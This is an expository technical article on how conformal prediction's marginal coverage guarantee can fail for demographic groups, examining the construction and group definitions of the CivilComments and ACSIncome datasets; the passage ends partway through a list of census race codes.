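# Testing uncertainty estimates across demographic groups with CivilComments and ACSIncome

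## What does a coverage guarantee promise, and how can it fail a minority?

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that add a measure of uncertainty to a predictive model's output. They replace the model's single answer for each case with a prediction set, which is either a set of labels or a range of values (also called a prediction interval). For example, if a model predicts a personal income of $48,000, the prediction set might run from $30,000 to $70,000. If a model sorts online comments into toxic and non-toxic, the prediction set might contain one label, or both if the comment is hard to judge.

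Coverage is the share of cases in which a prediction set contains the true answer. The user chooses the target coverage beforehand. It is written 1 − α, so α = 0.1 gives a target of 90%. Vladimir Vovk and others introduced this approach, conformal prediction, in 1999, and much of its appeal comes from a theorem that guarantees the target coverage for any model, however poor. The theorem applies to marginal coverage, which is averaged over the whole population. Group coverage, which is measured within a single group, can be far lower. Researchers measure this gap on public datasets, including CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled with the identities they mention, and ACSIncome, which comes from US census records.

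### Split conformal prediction

The standard method is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) describe for practitioners in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

1. Fit a model on one part of the data.
2. Take n labelled examples that played no part in the training. These form the calibration set. For each of them, compute a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number saying how badly the answer y fits the model's prediction for the input x. For a classifier the simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the true label.
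3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and pick the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold q.
4. For a new input x, admit to the prediction set every answer y whose score s(x, y) is at most q.

With 500 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the position is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which rounds up to 451. If the 451st smallest score is 0.82, the prediction set for a new case contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.18. An ordinary 90% quantile would be at position 450, but this calculation uses n + 1 instead of n to account for the new case itself. Because of this correction, a 90% target needs at least nine calibration examples. With fewer, the position is past the end of the list, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label.

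The guarantee is that a new case with input X and true answer Y satisfies

1 − α ≤ P(Y is in the prediction set for X) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper bound also requires that no two scores tie. With 500 calibration examples, the bounds are 90% and 90.2%. They apply to coverage averaged over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case, so coverage with any one calibration set can be somewhat above or below the target.

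The theorem's one assumption about the data is exchangeability. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) defines this as a joint distribution that stays the same under every permutation of the examples. Swapping the new case with any calibration case, for example, would not change the probabilities. Independent draws from a single population meet this condition.

The proof starts from the fact that the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the true answer's score is at most q. Under exchangeability, and without ties, that score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks when it is listed with the n calibration scores. The chance that it is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score, is therefore k/(n + 1). Split conformal prediction uses k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, which makes this chance at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than one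 to k, which gives the upper bound. In the example, the chance is 451/501, or 90.02%.

The argument holds however bad the model is. A worse model produces larger prediction sets, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) notes that these can even be infinite. The argument also uses one list of scores for the whole population, regardless of who the new case is, so the guarantee can hold overall while coverage for a minority falls short.

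### A score for incomes and a score for labels

Any score yields the marginal guarantee, but the score determines whether the prediction sets are larger for difficult cases than for easy ones. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) uses conformalized quantile regression for ACSIncome and a randomised form of adaptive prediction sets for CivilComments.

For a numerical answer such as income, the obvious score is the distance between the true value and the model's prediction. Its drawback is that everybody then receives an interval of the same width, 2q, although incomes vary more in some occupations than in others. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from a different kind of model. Quantile regression estimates, for people with given characteristics, the income below which a chosen share of them falls. It does so by penalising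 errors unequally: in fitting the 95% quantile, an estimate that is a dollar too low costs nineteen times as much as one that is a dollar too high. For a 90% target one fits the 5% and the 95% quantile. Write L(x) for the lower estimate and U(x) for the upper one. The score is

s(x, y) = max{L(x) − y, y − U(x)}.

Suppose the model gives a person the range $20,000 to $60,000. If the true income is $72,000, the score is 12,000, the distance by which the range missed. If the true income is $50,000, the score is the larger of −30,000 and −10,000, which is −10,000. A negative score means that the income fell inside the range. The final interval runs from L(x) − q to U(x) + q, so a threshold q of 5,000 would widen the range to $15,000–$65,000, and a threshold of −3,000 would narrow it to $23,000–$57,000. In a simulation where the spread of the answers changed strongly with the input, Romano and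 colleagues' intervals averaged 1.99 in length, compared with 2.91 for the fixed-width method, and both methods covered about 91% of the answers.

The correction q is still one number for the whole population. If the fitted quantiles are nearly right for most people but give much too narrow an interval for one group, q will be too small for that group.

For labels, the simplest score (1 minus the probability of the true label) has a related weakness. It applies the same cut-off to cases where one label is almost certain and to cases where the model can hardly choose. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this produces the smallest sets on average but tends to undercover hard subgroups and overcover easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets, the method of Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, use the whole ranking of labels. Write p(1), p(2) and so on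 for the model's probabilities in descending order. The score of the label in rank k is

s = p(1) + p(2) + … + p(k).

If three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first two labels.

The randomised form subtracts a random fraction u of the label's own probability from this sum, with u uniform between 0 and 1, so that coverage hits the target exactly: s = p(1) + … + p(k) − u·p(k). For example, if the same three probabilities are correct and the target is 50%, with a threshold of 0.5, the top label enters the set when 0.6 − 0.6u is at most 0.5. This happens with probability 5/6, and otherwise the set is empty. Coverage is then 5/6 × 0.6 = 50%, whereas always returning the top label would give 60%.

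The randomisation matters a good deal when there are only two labels, as in the toxic-comment task, because without it the less likely label always scores exactly 1. If the classifier is then wrong on a tenth or more of the calibration set, the 90% threshold is 1 and every comment receives both labels, even the clear cases.

Romano and colleagues tested the score in a simulation with ten labels in which a fifth of the cases differed systematically from the rest. They looked for the slice of the data with the worst coverage. Coverage there stayed close to 90% with their method when the underlying classifier was good, but fell well short with the simple probability score, even when that score used the true probabilities. A better score can reduce the differences between groups, but no theorem guarantees that it will remove them.

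### How an average can hide a group

Suppose a population has 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the same threshold applies to everyone. The model fits group B less well, so its members tend to have higher scores, and a larger share of them exceed the threshold. If the prediction sets miss the true answer for 60 people in A and 40 in B, coverage is 93.3% in A and 60% in B. Across the whole population, the sets miss 100 of 1,000 people, so marginal coverage is exactly 90%. The guarantee holds, and a user who checks only the average won't see the low coverage in group B.

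Suppose group B grows to half the population, while the makeup of each group and the threshold stay the same. The sets then miss about 33 of 500 people in A and 200 of 500 in B, so average coverage falls to 76.7%. It would be 85% if B were a quarter of the population and 60% if B were all of it. In general, average coverage is the sum over groups of each group's share times its coverage, so a change in the shares can change the average when group coverages differ. If A were the whole population, coverage would rise to 93.3%, and the sets would be larger than they need to be.

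Recalibrating on the new, half-and-half population would bring average coverage back to 90%, because the calibration cases and new cases would again be exchangeable. It would do this by raising the common threshold, which would leave coverage below 90% for B and above 90% for A.

A marginal coverage guarantee protects smaller groups less. If the prediction sets miss at most a share α of all people, they can miss up to a share α/δ of a group that makes up a share δ of the population. With a 90% target, coverage for a group that is half the population cannot drop below 80%, but coverage for a group that is a tenth of the population can drop to zero. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this extreme, with sets that always cover a 90% majority and never cover the remaining 10%.

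Vovk objects to averaging error rates across groups. He writes that if a method with a nominal error rate of 5% errs for 10% of men and for no women, both men and women "can be unhappy with calling 5% the probability of ...".

The pattern also occurs in medical data. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) compares two ways of calibrating forecasts of brain ventricle volume over time. Calibrating once on the whole population gave bands of similar width for every group, and these bands covered too few of the true trajectories. The shortfall was worst for high-risk or underrepresented groups, such as Black and Asian participants, patients with mild cognitive impairment and people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Calibrating separately within each subgroup gave wider bands that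 reached the target coverage.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every individual

One might ask for more than group coverage, namely that the prediction set contain the true answer with probability 1 − α for every single input x:

P(Y is in the prediction set for X, given X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Under 95% marginal coverage, the doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients on average, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25. Coverage for every input is attractive because it would rule this out.

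Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at every input for all possible distributions of the data. For numerical answers, a method that guaranteed coverage of 1 − α at every input would have to return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α, at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability. For labels, each possible label would have to be in the set with probability at least 1 − α, so the expected size of the set would be at least 1 − α times the number of labels. For a toxic-comment classifier with two labels and 90% coverage, that is 1.8 labels. A procedure that ignores the comment does equally well by returning both labels with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise.

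An example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a method returns a narrow income range for a person whose record contains enough precise measurements that no calibration case matches it. A second population could be identical except that people with almost the same record earn ten times as much. A calibration set of ordinary size would almost certainly contain none of these people, so the method would receive the same kind of data from both populations and return the same narrow range, which would be wrong in the second. To be safe in every conceivable population, the method would have to include nearly every possible income in its range.

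Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement: coverage of 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however it is defined. A crude way to meet it is to raise marginal coverage to 1 − αδ, which is enough by the arithmetic of the previous part. For a 95% target and subgroups of at least 10%, this means building 99.5% intervals, which are about 43% wider than 95% intervals if errors are normally distributed. Their main theorem is that, when the inputs are continuous, no method can do essentially better than constructions of this kind. This is because the requirement covers too many possible subgroups, including sets of people that nobody would think of as a group.

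Both results have exceptions. Vovk's theorem does not apply to inputs that have a positive probability of recurring, because a method can calibrate on earlier cases with the same input. Membership of a group defined in advance recurs in this way. Barber and colleagues give the example of men under 25, men from 25 to 35, and so on, and show that informative intervals are possible when the collection of subgroups is simple enough relative to the number of calibration examples. If the relation between inputs and answers is assumed to vary smoothly, coverage for individual inputs is also attainable in the limit of unlimited data, but the guarantee no longer holds for every distribution or at a fixed sample size.

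Later work has not overturned the limit. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still counts it among the fundamental limits of inference without distributional assumptions, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists weaker definitions that partly avoid it. One requires that coverage errors, weighted by a function h of the input, average to zero. If h equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside, this means that coverage within the group must equal the target level. Researchers who test on CivilComments and ACSIncome settle for this kind of weaker guarantee, for groups they name beforehand.

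### Four ways for a population to change

The growth of group B from a tenth to half of the population is a subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of the groups change but the distribution within each group stays the same. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, write the new population as a mixture λ₁P₁ + … + λₖPₖ, where only the weights λ change and the group distributions P do not. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation of inputs to answers does not. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a disease classifier calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, then used where 95% of patients are adults. Under label shift, the proportions of the answers change but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same, as when toxic comments become more frequent but read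 the same as before. A within-group shift is a change in a group's cases or in how its inputs relate to answers, for instance when people start using a new slur against one minority.

These categories overlap. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) treats a change in group shares as a special case of covariate shift, which is correct as long as the group is one of the inputs. If the model does not receive the group, the same change can alter the relation between the remaining inputs and the answer. For example, two people with identical records may earn different amounts in different states, so the typical income for that record depends on how many people live in each state. When groups are defined partly by the label, as in CivilComments, a change in their proportions can shift inputs and answers at once.

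A method that achieves the target coverage in every group also achieves it overall after a subpopulation shift, but may not after a within-group shift. If every group has coverage of at least 90%, so does any mixture of the groups, because an average of numbers that are all at least 90% cannot be lower. Bhattacharyya and Barber therefore call a guarantee of group coverage strictly stronger than a guarantee for one particular new mixture. A method with group coverage needs no forecast of how the mixture will change, provided that the distribution within each group stays the same. After a within-group shift, a group's calibration examples no longer represent its new members, and coverage can fall even in a group that met the target before.

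## What does CivilComments contain, and how are its sixteen groups made?

CivilComments contains reader comments from news websites. Crowdworkers rated every comment for toxicity and, for about a quarter of them, also noted which identities the text mentions. Researchers use the data to check whether a toxicity classifier makes more mistakes on comments that mention, say, Muslims or Black people. The usual version has 448,000 comments and sixteen groups. Each group combines an identity with a toxicity label, such as toxic comments that mention women.

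### From a comment plugin to a benchmark

The comments come from Civil Comments, a plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017, according to TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets. When the company behind it closed in 2017, it made its public comments available to researchers as an open archive, which Civil Research Data (2018) posted online in November 2018. The archive includes the text, article, publication and time of each comment, but no user identifiers.

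Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, added the labels in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). They wanted to measure a known fault of toxicity classifiers, which learn to treat the names of frequently attacked groups as signs of toxicity. One of their tests used simple sentences built from templates, pairing non-toxic sentences that contained the word "homosexual" with toxic sentences that did not. An early version of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, gave the non-toxic sentence the lower toxicity score in only 43% of pairs, which is worse than chance. A later version, trained to reduce the problem, scored the non-toxic sentence lower in 91% of pairs.

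Because template sentences are much simpler than real comments, Borkan and colleagues also released 1.8 million real comments with toxicity labels. About 450,000 of these also have identity labels. The team used models to select some of this subset for likely mentions of an identity, so that raters would see such content often. The subset is therefore not a random sample. Toxic comments make up 8% of the full collection and about 11% of the subset, based on the ratio of 7.85 non-toxic comments to every toxic one that LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) report in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. Marginal coverage may therefore differ between this data and a real news site.

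The version with sixteen groups comes from *WILDS* by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), a benchmark of ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. Koh and colleagues kept only the comments with identity labels and left out about 1.5 million others. They divided the articles at random, which gave 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing.

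### How the raters labelled a comment

Borkan and colleagues define a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave the conversation. Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". To label identities, they answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list. Human readers can recognise references that a search for identity words would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god".

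At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each comment for toxicity, and *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) notes that some comments had more than 100 raters. The released score is the fraction of raters who assigned the label. Raters saw each comment alone, without any comment it replied to, so they could easily misjudge irony or a quotation.

Koh and colleagues turn these fractions into yes-or-no labels by majority vote, both for toxicity and for identities. *Striving for data-model efficiency* (2022) counts a comment as toxic if its score is at least 0.5, so a tie, such as five raters out of ten, counts as toxic. It uses the same cut-off to determine whether a comment mentions an identity.

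### From 24 identities to sixteen groups

The released data have 24 identity columns, which cover gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Koh and colleagues reduce them to eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Six of these are original columns. The other two are mergers:

- LGBTQ combines the columns for homosexual, bisexual, other sexual orientation, transgender and other gender.
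- Other religions combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religion.

Koh and colleagues merged columns to get groups large enough to estimate accuracy reliably. They dropped psychiatric or mental illness because it had too few examples. They add that classifiers seemed to do better on it than on the other identities, so it was unlikely to be the worst group. Seven more columns have no group of their own: heterosexual, Asian, Latino, other race or ethnicity, physical disability, intellectual or learning disability, and other disability.

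Merging identities into one group can hide poor results for one of them, just as a population average can. When Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective on real comments, Jewish was among the identities for which the classifier's scores leaned most towards toxic. The WILDS version puts comments that mention Jewish people in the same group as comments about Hindus, Buddhists and atheists.

The last step is to split each identity by label, which gives 8 × 2 = 16 groups. Koh and colleagues do this to detect both false alarms and missed abuse. Without the split, a classifier could appear equally accurate for two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse in comments about the other.

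The table gives Koh and colleagues' counts of test comments in each group and the toxic share calculated from those counts.

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Toxic share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15.4% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 13.8% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27.5% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9.4% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23.3% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 14.9% |
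| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 31.5% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28.2% |

The largest group is 27 times the size of the smallest. Christian is the only identity with a toxic share below the dataset's overall 11%, while almost a third of the comments that mention Black people are toxic. A classifier trained on such data can lower its average error by treating the word "Black" as a sign of toxicity, even in a harmless comment.

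### What the groups mean for coverage

Because the groups depend on the label, coverage among toxic comments that mention Black people is the share of those comments whose prediction set contains the label "toxic". Suppose a method ignores the text and always returns the set {non-toxic}. With 7.85 non-toxic comments for every toxic one, its marginal coverage is 88.7%, close to a 90% target. Its coverage is 90.6% among test comments that mention Christians, so it would pass a test of group coverage for that identity. But its coverage is 0% on toxic comments, which is visible only when the comments are split by label.

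Each group is defined partly by the toxicity label, which the model has to predict, so a new comment's group is unknown at prediction time. WILDS does not supply identity labels at test time either, but Koh and colleagues consider them fairly easy to predict from the text. A conformal method tests each candidate toxicity label in turn, so it can compare "toxic" with a threshold from toxic calibration comments and "non-toxic" with a threshold from non-toxic ones.

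The groups also overlap. One example in WILDS is a comment asking what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing, and it counts towards both identities. If its prediction set misses the true label, coverage falls in both groups, so low coverage in both is not two independent pieces of evidence. A method that calibrates each group separately would have two thresholds for this comment and need a rule for choosing between them. Multiplying each group's coverage by its share of comments and adding the results also doesn't give marginal coverage, because comments in several groups are counted more than once.

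Giving every combination of the eight identities and the label its own group would avoid the overlap and make 2⁹ = 512 groups. Koh and colleagues trained a model this way, and it performed much like their others. The division is too fine for evaluation, because the test set has only 261 comments per combination on average and far fewer for the rare ones. Koh and colleagues say that accuracy on such intersections is difficult to estimate from this dataset.

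At least 61,928 of the 133,782 test comments (46%) mention none of the eight identities, so they belong to no group. This follows because the numbers in the table add up to 71,854, which counts every comment in a group at least once. Coverage in the sixteen groups doesn't determine coverage for the remaining comments. For example, if coverage were 90% for comments that mention an identity and 80% for the 46% that do not, marginal coverage would be about 85%. Results for the sixteen groups alone would not reveal this shortfall, so an experiment should also report coverage for the whole test set or for the remaining comments.

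### Worst-group accuracy from 2021 to 2026

Most work on CivilComments measures accuracy instead of coverage. The standard metric is worst-group accuracy, a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Koh and colleagues chose it over the metrics Borkan and colleagues proposed, partly because some of those can mislead when a classifier must use one threshold for everyone. Split conformal prediction also uses one threshold for everyone, so it makes sense to check for low coverage in groups with low accuracy.

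For the 2021 baselines, Koh and colleagues started from DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained it with the standard method of minimising average error. Average accuracy on the test set was 92.2%, but worst-group accuracy was 56.0%, only slightly better than random guessing. The model did poorly on toxic comments, which are a minority of the training data. For example, its accuracy was 57.4% on toxic comments that mention other religions.

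Koh and colleagues got most of the improvement by showing the model toxic and non-toxic comments equally often. This raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy to 89.8%, without using the identity labels. Their best worst-group accuracy, 70.0%, came from group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. They used four groups for it, defined by the toxicity label and whether the comment mentions Black identity. The extra 0.8 points are less than the standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs.

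Balancing the labels changed where the errors fell. For group DRO with balanced labels, accuracy on non-toxic comments was lower for identities with a higher toxic share in the table. It was 72.2% for Black, 73.4% for White, 76.0% for LGBTQ, 80.7% for Muslim and 92.6% for Christian. This ordering holds across all eight identities, except that male and other religions are swapped. On toxic comments, accuracy was highest for Black (79.6%) and lowest for Christian (69.2%). One would expect this pattern from a classifier that treats the mention of certain identities as evidence of toxicity.

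More recent methods have added about three points. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) compares twelve training methods on the sixteen groups. Ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 58.6%. The best method, LEIA, reaches 72.9%, with an average accuracy of 90.9%. LISA reaches 72.6%, GIC 72.5%, and the paper's proposed method 71.0%.

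In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tried to form groups without identity labels. They trained two classifiers in the ordinary way, one from the language model BERT and one from its successor RoBERTa. They used a large language model to propose superficial text patterns that might mislead a classifier, then tested whether the two classifiers relied on them. Retraining with groups built from these patterns matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that an earlier method achieved with hand-labelled groups.

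BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. The results therefore compare training methods on small, old models and do not show how well a current large language model would do.

Simpler classifiers can fail in the opposite direction from the first DistilBERT baseline. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a text classifier that takes about a minute to fit on a workstation has its lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black identity, wrongly flagging more than half of them as toxic. Its accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention Muslims is 60.1%. Because the identity and label with the lowest accuracy depend on the classifier, a coverage experiment should report results for every group.

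### Different groups under the same name

Scores for "CivilComments" are comparable only if they use the same groups, and often they don't. LaBonte and colleagues point out that two versions exist, both on the WILDS split. One keeps the identities separate, while the other merges them into a single feature, which leaves only four groups (toxic or non-toxic, with or without any listed identity). They use the four-group version and list five earlier papers that do the same, along with three that keep the identities separate.

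Merging groups tends to raise the worst score, whether that score is accuracy or coverage. Group DRO with balanced labels, for example, has an accuracy of 69.2% on the worst of the sixteen groups. Weighted by group size, its average accuracy is about 75% over the eight toxic groups and 86% over the eight non-toxic ones. Among comments that mention an identity, merging would therefore raise the lowest accuracy from 69% to about 75% without any change to the classifier. This estimate counts comments with several identities more than once, and the four-group version also includes comments with no identity, on which a classifier might do worse.

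Most of the 2026 papers on training methods use all sixteen groups, including *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, *UNMASK* and *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*. The last of these reports the lowest accuracy over the sixteen overlapping groups on the official test set. But papers often copy older results for comparison. The 70.1% that Ravuru and Srivastava set out to match comes from a 2023 paper, and the comparison is fair only if that paper also used sixteen groups.

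Researchers have divided the comments in several other ways:

- *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) forms four groups from the label and the mention of Black identity alone.
- *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses the eight identities without splitting them by label.
- *Striving for data-model efficiency* keeps only the four largest identities (female, male, Christian and Muslim), because the test sets for some others are very small.
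- *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) assigns each comment to the first identity it mentions, which removes the overlap between identities.

The last of these also draws on the full 1.8 million comments instead of the WILDS subset. In its test set, 18,217 of 20,000 comments (91%) count as mentioning no identity, a much higher share than in WILDS, probably because raters never checked most of the full collection for identities.

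In a coverage experiment, the most important choice is between eight and sixteen groups. Coverage can be 90% for each of the eight identities but very low for toxic comments. This happens for comments about Christians with the method that always returns {non-toxic}.

### Criticisms of the groups and labels

The groups record whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. A classifier could classify harmless comments about Black people correctly and still misjudge comments written by Black people, for instance in African-American Vernacular English. Koh and colleagues chose this definition deliberately, arguing that it suits anonymous comments. They also cite evidence that language software does worse on some dialects, a related problem that they say needs its own tests. CivilComments cannot be used for such tests because its archive does not identify users.

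*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which uses CivilComments as one of its test cases, notes that a toxic comment labelled with an identity may not be attacking that identity. A comment that defends Muslims by insulting a politician would belong to the group of toxic comments that mention Muslims, so low coverage in this group does not prove that a classifier misses attacks on Muslims. Raters also marked identity attacks as a separate type of toxicity, which offers a partial remedy. Koh and colleagues did not use these labels to define the groups, but they included them in the WILDS package.

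Another criticism is that the majority vote gives the same label to a comment that six of ten raters found toxic and to one that all ten did. A borderline comment's label also depends heavily on who happened to rate it. If 40% of all potential raters consider a comment toxic, ten randomly chosen raters have a 37% chance of giving it a score of at least 0.5. If only 20% consider it toxic, the chance is 3%. For the borderline comment, a prediction set with both labels arguably best describes what people think, but coverage measures only whether the set contains the recorded label.

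Borkan and colleagues concede that reliable labels are a significant assumption that does not hold in every use. They tried to limit the problem by having many raters judge each comment and by testing on template sentences written to have clear labels. Koh and colleagues add that raters may disagree more about some identities than others, so part of the gap between groups may come from the labels rather than the classifier. One could test this by training a classifier on a single identity and seeing how accurate it can become, but they considered this infeasible because the groups are too small, with fewer than 4% of the training comments mentioning Black identity.

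Noisy labels limit a classifier's accuracy because it cannot reliably predict a label that is close to a coin toss. A conformal method can still reach 90% coverage by returning both labels more often. If the labels for one identity are noisier, equal coverage therefore requires less informative prediction sets for comments that mention it, even with the best possible classifier.

The comments also come from a short period, 2015 to 2017, and Koh and colleagues say that most were written within about a year. Online language changes quickly, and a term that is offensive today may not appear in the data. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the short period makes the dataset hard to use for studying change over time, and their benchmark instead tests changes in group proportions. Good group coverage on CivilComments is therefore evidence about English-language news comments from the mid-2010s,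 and it cannot rule out a shift within groups since then.

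## What does ACSIncome contain, and which groups can be drawn from it?

ACSIncome contains survey records of working people in the United States. A model has to predict each person's income from ten other facts in their record, such as age, occupation and education. The usual version has 1,664,500 records from 2018. Race and sex are among the ten facts, so a person's group is available to a method before it makes a prediction, unlike in CivilComments.

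### The threshold in UCI Adult

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced ACSIncome to replace UCI Adult, a set of 48,842 records from a 1994 census survey that had appeared in more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness. The task in UCI Adult is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and about 76% of people were below the threshold, as were 88% of Black people and 89% of women.

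A classifier can therefore be accurate on both groups by nearly always predicting "no". Logistic regression, a simple standard model, was right for 85% of all people in the Adult dataset, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Ding and colleagues call this atypical because models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

The $50,000 threshold would distort a coverage test in the same way. Like the method that always returns {non-toxic} in CivilComments, a method could give everyone the prediction set {at most $50,000}. Its coverage would be about 88% for Black people and 89% for women.

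To find out how much the results depended on the threshold, Ding and colleagues traced Adult to its source, the Current Population Survey, and rebuilt it with incomes in dollars. They then retrained their models with thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000. Both accuracy and the gaps between men and women changed substantially. For example, making a model predict high incomes equally often for men and women reduced its accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000.

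ACSIncome keeps Adult's $50,000 threshold so that researchers can use it in place of Adult. But incomes have risen since 1994, and 36.9% of the 2018 records exceed the threshold. In the rebuilt 1994 data, gradient-boosted trees (a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees) correctly identified 58.0% of White high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners. In the larger 2018 dataset, they identified 66.5% and 51.7%, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points. If every prediction set contained only the model's predicted label, these percentages would be the coverage for high earners of each race.

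### From a census survey to 1.66 million records

The Census Bureau sends the American Community Survey to about 3.5 million US households each year, and participation is mandatory. It publishes a sample of the individual responses, called the Public Use Microdata Sample. Ding and colleagues wrote folktables, a software package that downloads this data and turns it into five prediction tasks, including ACSIncome. Other tasks are to predict whether a person has public health insurance or commutes for more than 20 minutes.

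ACSIncome includes only people who are older than 16, usually worked at least one hour a week in the past year and had an income of at least $100. A test on ACSIncome therefore cannot measure a method's coverage for people without work.

The ten features are age, sex, race, marital status, education, occupation, class of worker, usual weekly hours, place of birth and relationship to the householder. Class of worker separates, for example, employees of private companies from government employees and the self-employed. The data guide *ACSIncome*, from the fairness software project Fairlearn, reports over 500 occupations and over 200 places of birth.

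Folktables offers ACSIncome for each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets, and also for the whole country. The whole-country dataset for 2018 has 1,664,500 records. However, Ding and colleagues give 1,599,229 in one of their comparisons, and later papers such as *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) use the same number. Results for "ACSIncome" can therefore come from slightly different sets of records.

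Always predicting "no" is correct for 63.1% of the 2018 records, compared with 77.1% for logistic regression and 79.7% for gradient-boosted trees. Ding and colleagues conjecture that a well-tuned combination of trees comes close to the best accuracy possible with these inputs. If so, much of the uncertainty about people's incomes would remain even with a better model, and a method's prediction sets have to reflect it.

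### A yes-or-no label or an income in dollars

The official task is to predict whether income exceeds $50,000. The records also contain the income itself, which ranges from $104 to $1,423,000 in the 2018 data, so a researcher can also use a model to predict the amount. The two tasks lead to different kinds of prediction set.

Because the label is yes or no, a prediction set can only be {yes}, {no}, both labels, or neither. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) tests coverage with such sets. Returning only the answer of the gradient-boosted trees gives 79.7% coverage, so reaching a 90% target means giving some people both labels. Even where the model is least certain, its answer should be right about half the time, so adding the second label corrects at most about one case in two. By this rough calculation, closing the 10.3-point gap takes both labels for at least a fifth of the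 population, and a set with both labels is uninformative.

Most coverage studies predict income in dollars instead. They include *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022), *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) and the work of Bairaktari and colleagues. The prediction set is then a range, and a wider range means a more uncertain prediction.

Any income range can be converted into a yes-or-no set by including the label for each side of $50,000 that the range touches. A range of $55,000–$90,000 becomes {yes}, and $30,000–$70,000 becomes {yes, no}. Whenever the range contains the true income, the set contains the true label, so the set's coverage is at least as high as the range's. A yes-or-no set can't be converted into a range, because {yes} fits an income of $51,000 as well as one of $500,000.

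The choice of task can also change which group has the lowest coverage. For the yes-or-no label, the difficult cases are people whose incomes are likely to fall near $50,000. For income in dollars, the two 2022 studies use the distance between the true and predicted income as the nonconformity score. These errors tend to be larger for people with high incomes, so a well-paid group may have low coverage on the dollar task and high coverage on the yes-or-no task.

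*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate form in which the model chooses among income brackets. Its classifier picks the right bracket for only 31.0% of people. With a 90% target, the standard method's prediction sets contain 5.35 brackets on average. A coverage figure for ACSIncome is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states which of the three tasks it used.

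### Possible groups and their sizes

The race variable has nine codes:

- White
- Black or African American
- American Indian
- Alaska Native
- American Indian or Alaska Native, for people who named specific tribes or did not specify further
- Asian
- Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander
- some other race
- two or more races

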